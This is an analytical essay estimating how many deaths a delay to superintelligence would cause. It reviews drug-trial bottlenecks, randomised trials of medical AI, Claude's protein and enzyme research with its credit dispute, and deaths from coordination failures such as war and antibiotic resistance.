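The number of deaths caused by delaying a cure hardly changes if the cure reaches people slowly, but it falls if some people never get it. If 30% of those who need the cure go without, the delay causes 30% fewer deaths. For a two-year delay to a treatment that would end deaths from ageing, the estimate falls from 78 million to about 55 million.

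Amodei seems to have become more worried about whether new medicines will reach the poor. In 2024 he wrote that medicines, once developed, generally reach the people who need them. In 2026 he told Patel that he trusted markets to deliver cures in rich countries, but feared that people in poor countries, and perhaps in rural Mississippi, would be left behind. He said Anthropic was working with philanthropists and groups that deliver medicine in Africa, India and Latin America, because delivery there would not happen on its own.

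### Whether AI could remove the other limits

Amodei accepts that data, experiments and institutions would limit AI at first, but expects AI to find ways around these bottlenecks over time. An AI might invent a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment, or build models of human cells good enough to predict which drugs will fail. It could also help redesign trials, or help governments create places where trials involve less bureaucracy.

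Robots could speed up the laboratory work. In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, Albergotti (2026) predicts that humanoid robots will handle mice and slice tissue around the clock, while AI plans each experiment from the results of the last. He expects breakthroughs to come from trial and error on an industrial scale, without the need to understand the biology first. If he is right, the lack of first principles matters less than Javorsky thinks, but experiments on aging would still have to wait for the mice to age.

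Teslo agrees that AI can already help at the margins of a trial, by drafting applications, choosing hospitals, finding suitable patients and managing data. Osteoporosis gives a rough idea of the gain. Following the Phase III participants takes about four years of the 12-year route. If abundant expert labour made everything else ten times as fast, the whole route would take about 4.8 years. That is 2.5 times as fast, which would save many lives but falls far short of Amodei's tenfold speed-up.

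Faster trials would require an earlier measure of success. Bone density is an obvious one, since it changes long before fractures occur. Teslo writes that getting it recognised as a substitute for counting fractures took 12 years, even though the science was adequate. Different companies held the trial data, nobody had much reason to pay for work that would benefit competitors, and the regulatory procedure was long and opaque. AI could have done the analysis quickly if the companies had handed over the data.

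Regulatory permission is harder to speed up than labour. Teslo compares clinical trials with housing in London, where developers have long known how to build homes but planning rules stop them. Someone from an AI company told her that AI would soon be persuasive enough to overcome resistance to changing such rules. That would be an uncomfortable solution, because an AI that could persuade governments to rewrite their laws would also have much of the power that worries people about superintelligence.

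Some people think even Amodei is too cautious. They expect AI to keep improving after it matches a "country of geniuses", and to build vast numbers of robots, much faster computers and perhaps molecular machines. If so, nobody can be confident that any of today's bottlenecks would last. They may be right, but their argument depends on the systems whose danger is in dispute, and it doesn't support claims about AI of roughly human ability.

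Today's drug approvals can't settle the disagreement. Primack and Rychlewski complained in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (September 2026) that rhetoric is no substitute for results. But if a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, companies began work on most of this year's new medicines between about 2011 and 2016, before modern AI could have helped.

Earlier signs would be more useful. If Amodei is right, researchers should soon produce several tools as important as CRISPR each year instead of about one, and predictions from cell studies or computer models should begin to match results in patients. AI-designed drugs should then pass Phase II trials more often and show larger benefits. If the number of drug candidates grows while approvals stay level and companies wait longer to start trials, testing is limiting progress.

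Trial rules also differ between countries. In Australia, an ethics committee can approve most early trials without prior permission from the national regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo that trial sites there can start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as in the United States. In a decade, Chinese biotech companies' share of large Western drug firms' licensing deals has grown from almost none to more than half. Teslo attributes this partly to faster trials, although lower costs may also have helped. Companies in all these countries can use much the same AI, so if new treatments increase mainly where trials are quick, rules are holding medicine back more than a shortage of intelligence is.

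## What narrow AI and general-purpose models have delivered in medicine

Doctors and drug companies have used AI long enough to give some idea of how many deaths it can prevent without superintelligence. A program that finds more tumours or designs molecules faster makes delaying superintelligence less harmful only if fewer people die as a result, and researchers have rarely checked whether they do. In 2024 the cardiologist Eric Topol reviewed all 88 randomised trials of medical AI published until then. None had deaths as its main outcome, and most measured intermediate results, such as whether doctors found a polyp in the colon.

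### What AlphaFold leaves unsolved

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists used to spend months or years working out a single shape in the laboratory. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, usually within minutes or hours and often accurately enough to use. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs.

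Predicted shapes also help biologists find new proteins. The Innovative Genomics Institute describes how Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR gene editing, and her colleagues searched for unknown relatives of a CRISPR enzyme called Cas13. Biologists usually look for proteins whose amino acid sequences resemble a known one, but sequences can change almost beyond recognition as proteins evolve, while the shape stays much the same. Doudna's team combined AlphaFold 2's predictions with older software and found Cas13 enzymes that nobody had identified before.

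A drug developer needs to know much more than a protein's shape. AlphaFold doesn't show which of the roughly 20,000 kinds of human protein drives a disease, or what would happen to a patient if a drug blocked it. It mostly gives a still picture of a protein, though proteins move. It can help predict how a molecule will fit into a protein, but not whether the molecule will damage the liver. Many drugs fail in Phase II because their developers chose the wrong target, and a more accurate structure of that target wouldn't prevent this.

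### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, also used AI to look for a drug target. Its software proposed an enzyme called TNIK as a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years of diagnosis. The company then used AI to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks TNIK.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised, placebo-controlled Phase IIa trial. According to BiopharmaTrend, 71 patients at 22 sites in China took a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The researchers measured how much air patients could forcibly breathe out after a full breath. This volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams of the drug once a day, and fell by 20.3 millilitres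 in the placebo group.

An improvement is striking in a disease that normally gets steadily worse, but each of the trial's four groups had only about 18 patients. A half-litre change in one patient's volume would move a group's average by 28 millilitres, nearly a quarter of the difference between the drug and the placebo. The researchers wrote that serious side effects from treatment were rare and about as common in every group, as Drug Discovery and Development reports. The side effects that most often made patients stop treatment were liver toxicity and diarrhoea. The trial was too small and too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

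The company's claims about speed are easier to relate to deaths from delay. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that the company takes an average of 13 months from starting a project to choosing a molecule for trials, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. If those figures are right, AI saves 17 to 35 months per drug, or 12 to 24% of a 12-year route to approval. Insilico chose the comparison itself, and the time saved matters little unless its molecules are as good as those that take longer to find.

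### Approvals and success rates

When it published the rentosertib results, Insilico conceded that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet made it through clinical testing. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the FDA is due to decide on in early 2027. People disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Approval would be a success for computer-aided drug design but would prevent few deaths, because psoriasis rarely kills.

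Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a form of motor neurone disease, for example, did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Bilodeau reports that AI-discovered drugs have tended to do better than traditional ones in Phase I, though the advantage might not last in later phases.

About 70% of all drugs pass Phase I. If AI raised that to 90% and changed nothing else, the share of drugs that succeed overall would rise from about 10% to 13%. For a disease with no treatment and one new candidate a year, the first successful drug would arrive about two years sooner. But if the extra drugs that passed Phase I were safe but ineffective, they would fail in Phase II and patients would gain nothing.

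About a third of drugs pass Phase II, according to the FDA figures that AIAIAI.FYI cites. Too few AI drugs have finished that phase to show whether they do better. Even if ten AI drugs were no better than average, there would be about a 20% chance that five or more would pass. Researchers would need results from about 60 drugs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 50% from the usual 33%. They would also have to agree beforehand on what makes a drug "AI-discovered", because companies may be keener to use the label for drugs that succeed.

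### Mammograms and chest X-rays

Researchers have much better evidence about AI that reads scans. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, a commercial AI program scored the AI group's mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist then read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

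Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers than screening without it, and gave radiologists 44% less reading to do. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. A better test of screening is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear mammogram and the next scheduled one. Radiologists may have missed these tumours, or the tumours may have grown very quickly.

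*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) therefore compared interval cancers in the two groups. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial met its aim of showing that screening with AI was "noninferior", meaning not worse than standard screening by more than a margin chosen in advance.

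AusDoc describes the difference as a 12% cut in interval cancers, which overstates the evidence. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, and a gap of 11 could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The AI group also had 27% fewer interval cancers of types other than luminal A, which is usually the least aggressive. That is encouraging, but it is based on even fewer cases.

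The trial compared cancers rather than deaths, so it cannot support an estimate of lives saved. It does show that one radiologist can do most of the work of two without missing noticeably more cancers. A country could use the time saved to screen more women, which would probably help some of them live longer.

AI could make a bigger difference where there is no radiologist. Since 2021, WHO has accepted software as an alternative to human readers when clinics use chest X-rays to screen people aged 15 or over for tuberculosis. The disease kills more than a million people a year, most of them in poorer countries. But a suspicious X-ray has to be followed by a laboratory test and then months of drugs, and a clinic that can't provide them will save few of the people the software flags. To estimate how many lives the software saves, researchers would have to follow patients through treatment, not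 just compare its accuracy with a radiologist's.

### Warnings from heart traces

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) reported the first large randomised trial designed to test whether medical AI could reduce deaths. The trial included 15,965 patients at hospitals in Taiwan. An AI program examined each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and estimated the risk that the patient would soon die. For a randomly chosen half of the patients, it sent the doctor a report, plus a warning if the risk was high.

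Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% of those whose doctors received no alert. Allowing for chance, the true reduction in the death rate could be from 1% to 30%. Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs, whose death rate was 31% lower in the alert group. Doctors gave these patients more intensive care, which probably explains part of the benefit, but the researchers could not say exactly how the alerts prevented deaths.

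A later Taiwanese trial found no clear reduction in deaths. Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested an alert for weakly pumping hearts among 13,631 hospital patients. Doctors diagnosed the condition more often with the alert, but 4.3% of patients in the alert group died within 30 days, compared with 4.5% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial's margin of error barely excludes a benefit as large as the average that Lin and colleagues found. However, the two alerts had different purposes, and 30 days may be too short for better treatment of a weak heart to save many lives.

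AI that detects people at risk can also fail when those people do not come for tests. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a review, describes an English trial with 23,745 participants, in which AI picked out people who might have atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Doctors diagnosed this or a related condition in 5.63% of the high-risk people in the AI group and 4.93% in the control group, too small a difference to rule out chance. Among those who took the test, the figure was 9.41%. This may be partly because people with symptoms were more willing to be tested, but the higher figure suggests that AI would have found more cases if more people had come.

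### Estimating deaths averted

In Lin and colleagues' trial, the alert lowered the 90-day death rate by 0.7 percentage points. As a rough estimate, it prevented one death for every 143 patients whose doctors used it, or about 56 deaths in the trial.

No one knows how many patients elsewhere are similar enough to benefit. Suppose hospitals used the alert for ten million a year. Then:

deaths averted = 10 million × 0.007 = 70,000 a year

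The trial's margin of error gives a range from about 4,000 to 129,000. The central figure is just over 0.1% of the 61 million deaths that WHO estimates for 2023. To prevent 1% of all deaths, hospitals would have to use the alert for about 87 million such patients a year.

Even the estimate of 70,000 may be too high. Hospitals with fewer intensive care beds could do less for a patient at high risk, and some of the patients whom the alert saved may have died of the same illness a few months later. Saving 70,000 lives a year would still be an excellent result for a program that reads a routine test, but it would hardly affect the argument about delay. Even if AI alerts prevented 1% of all deaths, the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a year's wait would fall only from 0.80 percentage points to 0.79, assuming that superintelligence would prevent every death.

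### Sepsis and the trouble with alerts

Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, looked for studies in which doctors or nurses used AI advice while treating adults. Their search ran to May 2026 and found nine that met their criteria. Eight tested alerts on patients, including the two Taiwanese trials. The table lists the figure with AI first.

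| Alert, country and year | Design | Patients | Main result | Did the researchers report deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of death from ECG, Taiwan, 2024 | Randomised | 15,965 | 3.6% v 4.3% died within 90 days | Yes, as the main outcome |
| Weak heart from ECG, Taiwan, 2025 | Randomised | 13,631 | 1.5% v 1.1% newly diagnosed | Yes, no clear difference |
| Weak heart from ECG, US, 2021 | Randomised by care team | 22,641 | 2.1% v 1.6% newly diagnosed | Not as a main outcome |
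| Sepsis, US, 2022 | Randomised | 598 | Antibiotics after 2.3 v 3.0 hours | Only as part of "days alive and out of hospital" (24.1 v 22.5) |
| Sepsis, Thailand, 2024 | Randomised by shift | 574 | 68.4% v 60.1% had antibiotics within an hour | Not as a main outcome |
| Sepsis, US, 2022 | Compared patients by how soon staff confirmed the alert | 6,877 | Death rate 3.3 points lower with prompt confirmation | Yes |
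| Sepsis, US, 2024 | Before and after introduction | 6,217 | Death rate 1.9 points lower | Yes |
| General decline, US, 2020 | Staggered introduction at 19 hospitals | 43,949 hospital stays | Death rate 16% lower | Yes |

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it quickly. In the two randomised trials of sepsis alerts, patients received antibiotics sooner, by about 40 minutes in the American trial and 4 minutes in the Thai one. The larger claims about saving lives come from non-randomised studies.

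The 2022 study of 6,877 patients, for example, compared patients whose alert a doctor or nurse confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. Staff may confirm an alert faster when the ward is quiet or the diagnosis is obvious, and those patients might have done better anyway. Taj and colleagues therefore judge the study to be at serious risk of bias. The 19-hospital study is more convincing because it compared hospitals that had already introduced the alert with others in the same health system that had not. However, the hospitals that introduced it first may also have had better emergency teams.

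Some alerts perform badly outside the studies that introduced them. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports an independent check of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals had installed. The model detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff received about seven false alarms for every correct alert. Many developers never find out how their alert affects patients. Only three of the 11 studies reviewed in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* covered the results of using an alert in real care.

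A high rate of false alarms can be tolerable if alarms are rare. In the 2024 American study, four in five alerts were wrong, but each nurse received fewer than two a month. Patients got antibiotics sooner only when the nurse decided to tell a doctor immediately. Even AI that predicts sepsis perfectly will save nobody if staff ignore it, so a hospital could gain as much from changing who receives the warning as from buying a more accurate model.

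### Language models as clinical aids

Only the ninth study that Taj and colleagues found involved a general-purpose language model. Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors a set of written cases and randomly chose half the doctors to have access to GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Across 244 completed cases, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for the others. The estimated benefit was two percentage points, with a plausible range from a loss of four points to a gain of eight.

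The surviving transcripts show that the doctors used the model, so the disappointing result cannot be explained by a failure to use it. They may have trusted their own first impressions over its answers, or not known what to ask. A doctor has to ask a chatbot a question, whereas an ECG alert arrives unprompted and concerns one danger to one patient.

Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial tested GPT-4, a 2023 model, so it is weak evidence about the far more capable models of 2026. It also involved no patients, so it could not measure deaths. Lin and colleagues needed almost 16,000 patients to detect a benefit of 0.7 percentage points, and it would take a trial of about the same size to show that a language model saved as many lives. Without such a trial, any estimate of how many lives language models save as clinical aids would be a guess.

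### Language models in the laboratory

General-purpose models have produced more results in laboratory research, but most of the claims come from the companies that sell them. Anthropic reports in *Claude accelerates protein design* that it asked its Claude models to design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. Many antibody drugs work by attaching to a protein and blocking it. Claude ran specialist protein-design software with little human help, and more than 20% of its designs attached to their targets. The rate ranged from 90% for the easiest target to zero for the hardest.

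Claude produced at least one working binder for 14 of the 15 targets, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. The article also reports that two outside laboratories tested the designs, which makes the result more credible. But researchers had already studied most of the targets extensively, so Claude may have learned useful facts about them in training. A binder is also only the beginning of a drug, which must still reach the right tissue, avoid provoking the immune system, and help patients.

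The specialist software did the calculations that require detailed knowledge of proteins. Claude took over the scientist's job of deciding which program to run, reading the results and trying again. That could matter a great deal if skilled people are scarce, as Piper argued, because a laboratory could run many such projects at once.

### The disputed enzyme

In September 2026, Anthropic claimed that its Claude model had discovered a new enzyme system. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents this as the first result from a biology laboratory that the company set up that spring. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme, and chose 20 for closer study.

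One agent noticed an odd arrangement of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. A row of short repeats lay beside two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA) and one for an unknown protein. Scientists first noticed CRISPR because it also has rows of repeats. Anthropic named the new system ART. The company's first experiments suggest that scientists may be able to program ART as they do CRISPR. Anthropic does not know what ART does in nature, and other scientists have not yet reviewed the paper. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released.

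According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic claimed only that Claude seemed to be the first to recognise the repeats and the additional protein as parts of a larger system. The company acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase, and Amodei said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

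Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). The Insider (2026), a Russian-language news site, gives his account in more detail. He says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago. He also says his group used data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says Claude found on its own. Over three years of working with Claude, he uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts about the enzymes, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

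Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the ART system. It also said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre has since begun winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other companies' models.

Both sides could be telling the truth. Mestre's work was unpublished, and two groups searching the same public data can find the same thing, as the similar system from Stanford suggests. His suspicion is reasonable, but The Insider reports no direct evidence that his drafts reached the training data, which outsiders cannot inspect. An independent examiner could partly test this by prompting the same model, without access to any database, for details that appear only in his drafts. If the model produced them, that would seriously undermine Anthropic's account. Failure to produce them would be some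 evidence for Anthropic's account but would not settle the matter, because models do not reliably reproduce everything they have learned.

The dispute over credit is separate from the question of how much time AI saved. If Mestre is right about his dates, scientists already had most of the discovery, and Claude's search mainly brought forward its publication. If Claude found ART independently, it still saved only the weeks or months an expert would have needed for the same search. The search was fast because its 950 agents worked at once, for a total of about 20,000 hours, or as many as one person works full-time in ten years.

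Even in the best case, patients would wait a long time to benefit. Scientists showed in 2012 that they could program CRISPR to cut DNA at a chosen place, and regulators first approved a CRISPR medicine in late 2023. Amodei told the UN Security Council that ART "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism" but also called the finding preliminary. He predicts that AI will make CRISPR-sized discoveries ten times as often, but one candidate with no known function is not yet much evidence of that.

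### Which results needed which kind of AI

All of the trial evidence of benefit to patients described here comes from narrow systems. The programs that score mammograms and ECGs do nothing else, and the sepsis alerts analyse a fixed set of measurements from hospital records. AlphaFold and Insilico's drug-design software are also narrow, though they cover a wider range of problems. If developers had stopped improving general-purpose models in 2023, doctors could still have had the mammography program and the heart alerts. This supports Javorsky's claim that narrow tools can help patients, but the measured effect on deaths is far too small to match what Bostrom expects from superintelligence.

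The comparison is a little unfair to general-purpose models, because developers of narrow tools started earlier. Some of the alert studies began before ChatGPT existed, and trials take years to run and publish. Drugs take even longer, so the record so far is also a poor guide to what narrow AI will eventually achieve.

General-purpose models were useful where the work was too varied for a single-purpose program. Claude's agents had to search a database, judge which oddities were worth pursuing and explain their choices, and its protein designers had to choose which tools to use. But scientists can do this work too, and Doudna's group found new enzymes with AlphaFold 2 and older software. The general-purpose model mainly reduced the number of skilled people these searches required. Language models may also prevent deaths by helping doctors and patients directly, and a large trial with a current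 model would be the best way to find out.

Other goals require stronger AI than any that exists. No AI can yet tell reliably from laboratory data which drugs will work in people, let alone design a set of treatments that would make an 85-year-old's body young again. AI proposed the target for the drug rentosertib and helped design the molecule, but researchers still had to give it to patients for 12 weeks to get a first indication that it worked. They will need a larger and longer trial to learn whether it saves lives.

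## Deaths from coordination failures, and whether AI could prevent them

Better drugs and heart alerts do little to protect people from shelling or from starvation in a besieged city. People who want advanced AI soon often hope it would prevent these deaths too, by helping governments reach agreements they now fail to reach. How many lives that could save depends on how many of these deaths result from failures to cooperate rather than from an intent to kill.

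### Two countries and an antibiotic

A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for everyone involved than one they could have reached by acting together. Suppose two neighbouring countries, A and B, must each decide whether to restrict sales of an antibiotic. In a country that restricts it, 1,000 people a year die because they need the drug and can't reach a doctor in time. A country that sells it freely avoids those deaths but breeds resistant bacteria, which kill 800 people a year in each country. The table gives the yearly deaths.

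| | B restricts sales | B sells freely |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts sales | A 1,000, B 1,000 | A 1,800, B 800 |
| A sells freely | A 800, B 1,800 | A 1,600, B 1,600 |

A loses 200 fewer people by selling freely, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both sell freely and each loses 1,600 people a year, although each would lose only 1,000 if both restricted sales. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Of the 3,200 deaths a year, 1,200 result from the failure to cooperate, and the other 2,000 would happen even if the two governments cooperated.

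The governments might fail to agree because they lack information. If neither knows that resistant bacteria cross the border, they will see no reason to negotiate.

Bargaining also takes time and effort. Two governments could settle the matter in a few meetings, but 190 governments form almost 18,000 pairs. They can all meet at a single conference instead, but then any country can stay out of the agreement and still benefit from everyone else's restraint.

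Even after both governments sign, each has a reason to cheat, because secretly selling the drug saves 200 of its people a year. If the other government finds out and abandons the treaty, the cheating country loses 600 more people a year than under the treaty. A government that looks only four years ahead therefore gains by cheating if it can hide the sales for more than three years. If inspectors exposed cheating within a few months, both governments would do better by keeping the treaty.

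A conflict of interest is not by itself a coordination failure. Suppose A owns vaccine doses that would save 5,000 people in A or 8,000 in B. If A keeps them, 3,000 more people die than if it gave them to B, but giving them away would make A worse off, so this doesn't meet the definition above. It would be a coordination failure if B could offer A something better in return, such as a share of B's vaccines in the next pandemic that would save 6,000 people in A, and the two failed to make the deal.

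### Whether wars are failed bargains

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that many wars are failures of this kind. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should usually be a settlement they both prefer to war. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 units to each. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning, and each side's losses from the war are equivalent to 10 units. A can expect 50 from a war (60 − 10) and B can expect 30 (40 − 10), so any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both. But if A's generals wrongly believe they have an 85% chance of winning, A will demand at least 75, which is more than B will give up, so they fight.

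Fearon's reasoning works best when each side wants territory or power and would rather avoid the deaths, but not when killing is the aim. For example, in 2025 a paramilitary force captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher and massacred civilians there. It is hard to think of a deal that both the killers and the victims would have preferred to the massacre.

The same is true of many famines. The World Peace Foundation's *War Famines* reports that all recent famines are associated with war, genocide or both. The foundation's *History & Future of Famine* attributes them partly to "the readiness of belligerents to inflict starvation". An army that starves a town to make it surrender is acting deliberately, not out of misunderstanding.

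### Deaths in war and famine

Organised violence killed around 244,600 people in 2025, or about 670 a day, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026). The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 of them. Attacks on civilians by armies and militias, which the programme calls one-sided violence, killed around 76,500. Fights between groups such as drug cartels killed 14,500.

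These figures are provisional. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) uses the same programme's data and gives more than 255,000 deaths for 2025. The count for 2024 has already risen a great deal. *Organized violence 1989–2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims* (Davies, Pettersson and colleagues, 2025) recorded almost 160,000 deaths, but OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) gives 187,000. If the 2025 count rises by the same proportion, it will reach about 286,000.

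War also kills through hunger, disease and cold. The World Peace Foundation cites a study of several countries in which the median was 1.19 such deaths for each violent one. At that ratio, the wars of 2025 would have caused about 290,000 further deaths, bringing the total to roughly 540,000. But the ratio varies widely, and Ukraine, which had the most violent deaths, has had no mass starvation.

Sudan shows how hard these deaths are to count. *War-time mortality in Sudan* matched names from social media surveys, private networks and obituaries, and used the overlap between the lists to estimate how many deaths were on none of them. Dabanga's *Death toll in Sudan's war 'vastly undercounted'* reports the result as more than 61,000 deaths in Khartoum State, 26,000 of them violent. Dabanga attributes the rest to preventable disease and starvation, but the estimate covers deaths from every cause,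 and some of those people would have died in peacetime.

Famine deaths overlap with these indirect deaths from war, so adding the two would count many people twice. Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past* cites an Our World in Data estimate that famines killed over a million people from 2020 to 2023, or more than 250,000 a year. The average was lower before that. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* estimates that famines have killed three to five million people since 1990.

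Both totals omit smaller famines. Our World in Data's *Famines and the deaths in them* (2025) includes only those that killed at least 100,000 people, and uses the median when several estimates seem equally credible. The World Peace Foundation's *How Many People Have Died of Famine in Gaza?* explains that death certificates name starvation or malnutrition in only a small fraction of famine deaths. Researchers therefore estimate how many more people died than usual.

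### Deaths from resistant bacteria and Covid-19

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 1.14 million fewer people would have died in 2021 if all the resistant infections had been non-resistant (plausible range 1.00 to 1.28 million). If those patients had had no infection at all, 4.71 million fewer would have died (4.23 to 5.19 million). The smaller figure is the better measure of the harm from resistance itself.

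Preventing most deaths from severe infection does not require a treaty. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that better hospital care and wider access to existing antibiotics could save 92 million lives between 2025 and 2050, whereas new drugs against one large class of bacteria would save 11.1 million. Deaths from antibiotic resistance among children under five fell by more than half between 1990 and 2021, without any binding agreement on antibiotic use. The researchers take this decline as a sign of how much preventing infection matters.

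New antibiotics are a good example of a coordination failure. Doctors rightly keep a new antibiotic in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to it, which means its developer sells very little. Every country would gain if they all paid for new drugs together, but each would prefer that the others paid.

WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that 22.1 million more people died from 2020 to 2023, during the Covid-19 pandemic, than expected from past trends. Countries reported only 7.0 million Covid deaths. The larger figure includes unrecorded Covid deaths and the deaths of people whom overwhelmed hospitals could not treat.

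Even perfect cooperation would not have prevented all 22.1 million deaths, because the virus spread easily and there was no vaccine in the first year. *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing on the COVID-19 pandemic* (Moore et al., 2022) estimates that sharing vaccines according to need could have saved more than a million lives by the end of 2021, or roughly 5% of the excess deaths. Rich countries that kept their doses were partly protecting their own people, so some of those million deaths reflect a conflict of interest rather than a coordination failure.

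### How many of these deaths are coordination failures

Nobody has measured the share of deaths caused by coordination failures, but a rough range can be estimated from some assumptions. For war, the high estimate counts every death in a conflict involving a state as the result of a failed bargain, and leaves out massacres and cartel violence. The low estimate assumes that only a third of those deaths occurred in wars that had a settlement both sides would have accepted and kept. Both estimates include deaths from hunger and disease caused by the fighting.

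For resistance, the high estimate is the roughly 430,000 lives that new drugs could save each year, and the low estimate is a quarter of that. The table's pandemic estimates are based on one pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 every 50 years. The low estimate includes only the million lives that sharing vaccines might have saved, while the high one rests on the assumption that full cooperation could have prevented half of all the deaths.

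| Cause | Deaths a year | From failed coordination, low | From failed coordination, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| War, including hunger and disease | 540,000 | 110,000 | 340,000 |
| Antibiotic resistance | 1,140,000 | 110,000 | 430,000 |
| Pandemics | 440,000 | 20,000 | 220,000 |
| Total | 2,120,000 | 240,000 | 990,000 |

On these assumptions, between about a tenth and a half of the deaths result from coordination failures, or 0.4 to 1.6% of all deaths each year. This estimate doesn't include everyone who dies of a disease that doctors can already treat, which would make it much higher. Rich countries could save many of those people without anyone else's agreement, so their deaths mostly don't result from coordination failures.

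Even the high estimate adds little to the case against delay. If AI would end all coordination failures and do nothing else, delaying it by a year would lead to up to 990,000 deaths. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by just over 0.01 percentage points. If AI would prevent every death, the delay would have to lower the risk by 0.8 percentage points. But a yearly average for war leaves out rare disasters. A one-in-1,000 chance each year of a nuclear war that killed a billion people would add a million expected deaths a year, roughly doubling the high estimate.

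### What AI is supposed to change

Bostrom writes that superintelligence with the right goals could predict the consequences of "world-scale decisions", help coordinate efforts to avoid war, and counter new bioweapons. He mentions these benefits briefly and doesn't explain how a government would come to trust the advice. In Fearon's example, an accurate forecast would help because if both governments believed that A had a 60% chance of winning, they would have a range of settlements to choose from.

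Amodei is much less hopeful about peace than about medicine. He sees "no strong reason" to think AI will favour peace or democracy, because people in conflict are working against each other and AI can help both sides. He expects it to improve propaganda and surveillance, which dictators rely on. He does hope AI could help citizens find common ground, make legal decisions more impartial and help people claim the benefits a government owes them, but he calls these ideas somewhat vague and perhaps unrealistically utopian.

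Amodei proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would build powerful AI first and deny rivals the chips they need. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Rivals would eventually be better off joining than competing. The plan would produce cooperation partly by making refusal too damaging, which is different from helping equals reach an agreement. By January 2026 he sounded less sure that people could handle the technology, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it was "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems were mature enough for such power.

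*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), by Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, builds on an idea from the economist Ronald Coase. If bargaining took no time, effort or money, people who suffered from pollution or noise could make a deal with whoever caused it. Usually too many people are involved to negotiate one. Krier suggests that everyone could have an AI agent that knew their preferences and negotiated for them, which would make deals among thousands of people practical.

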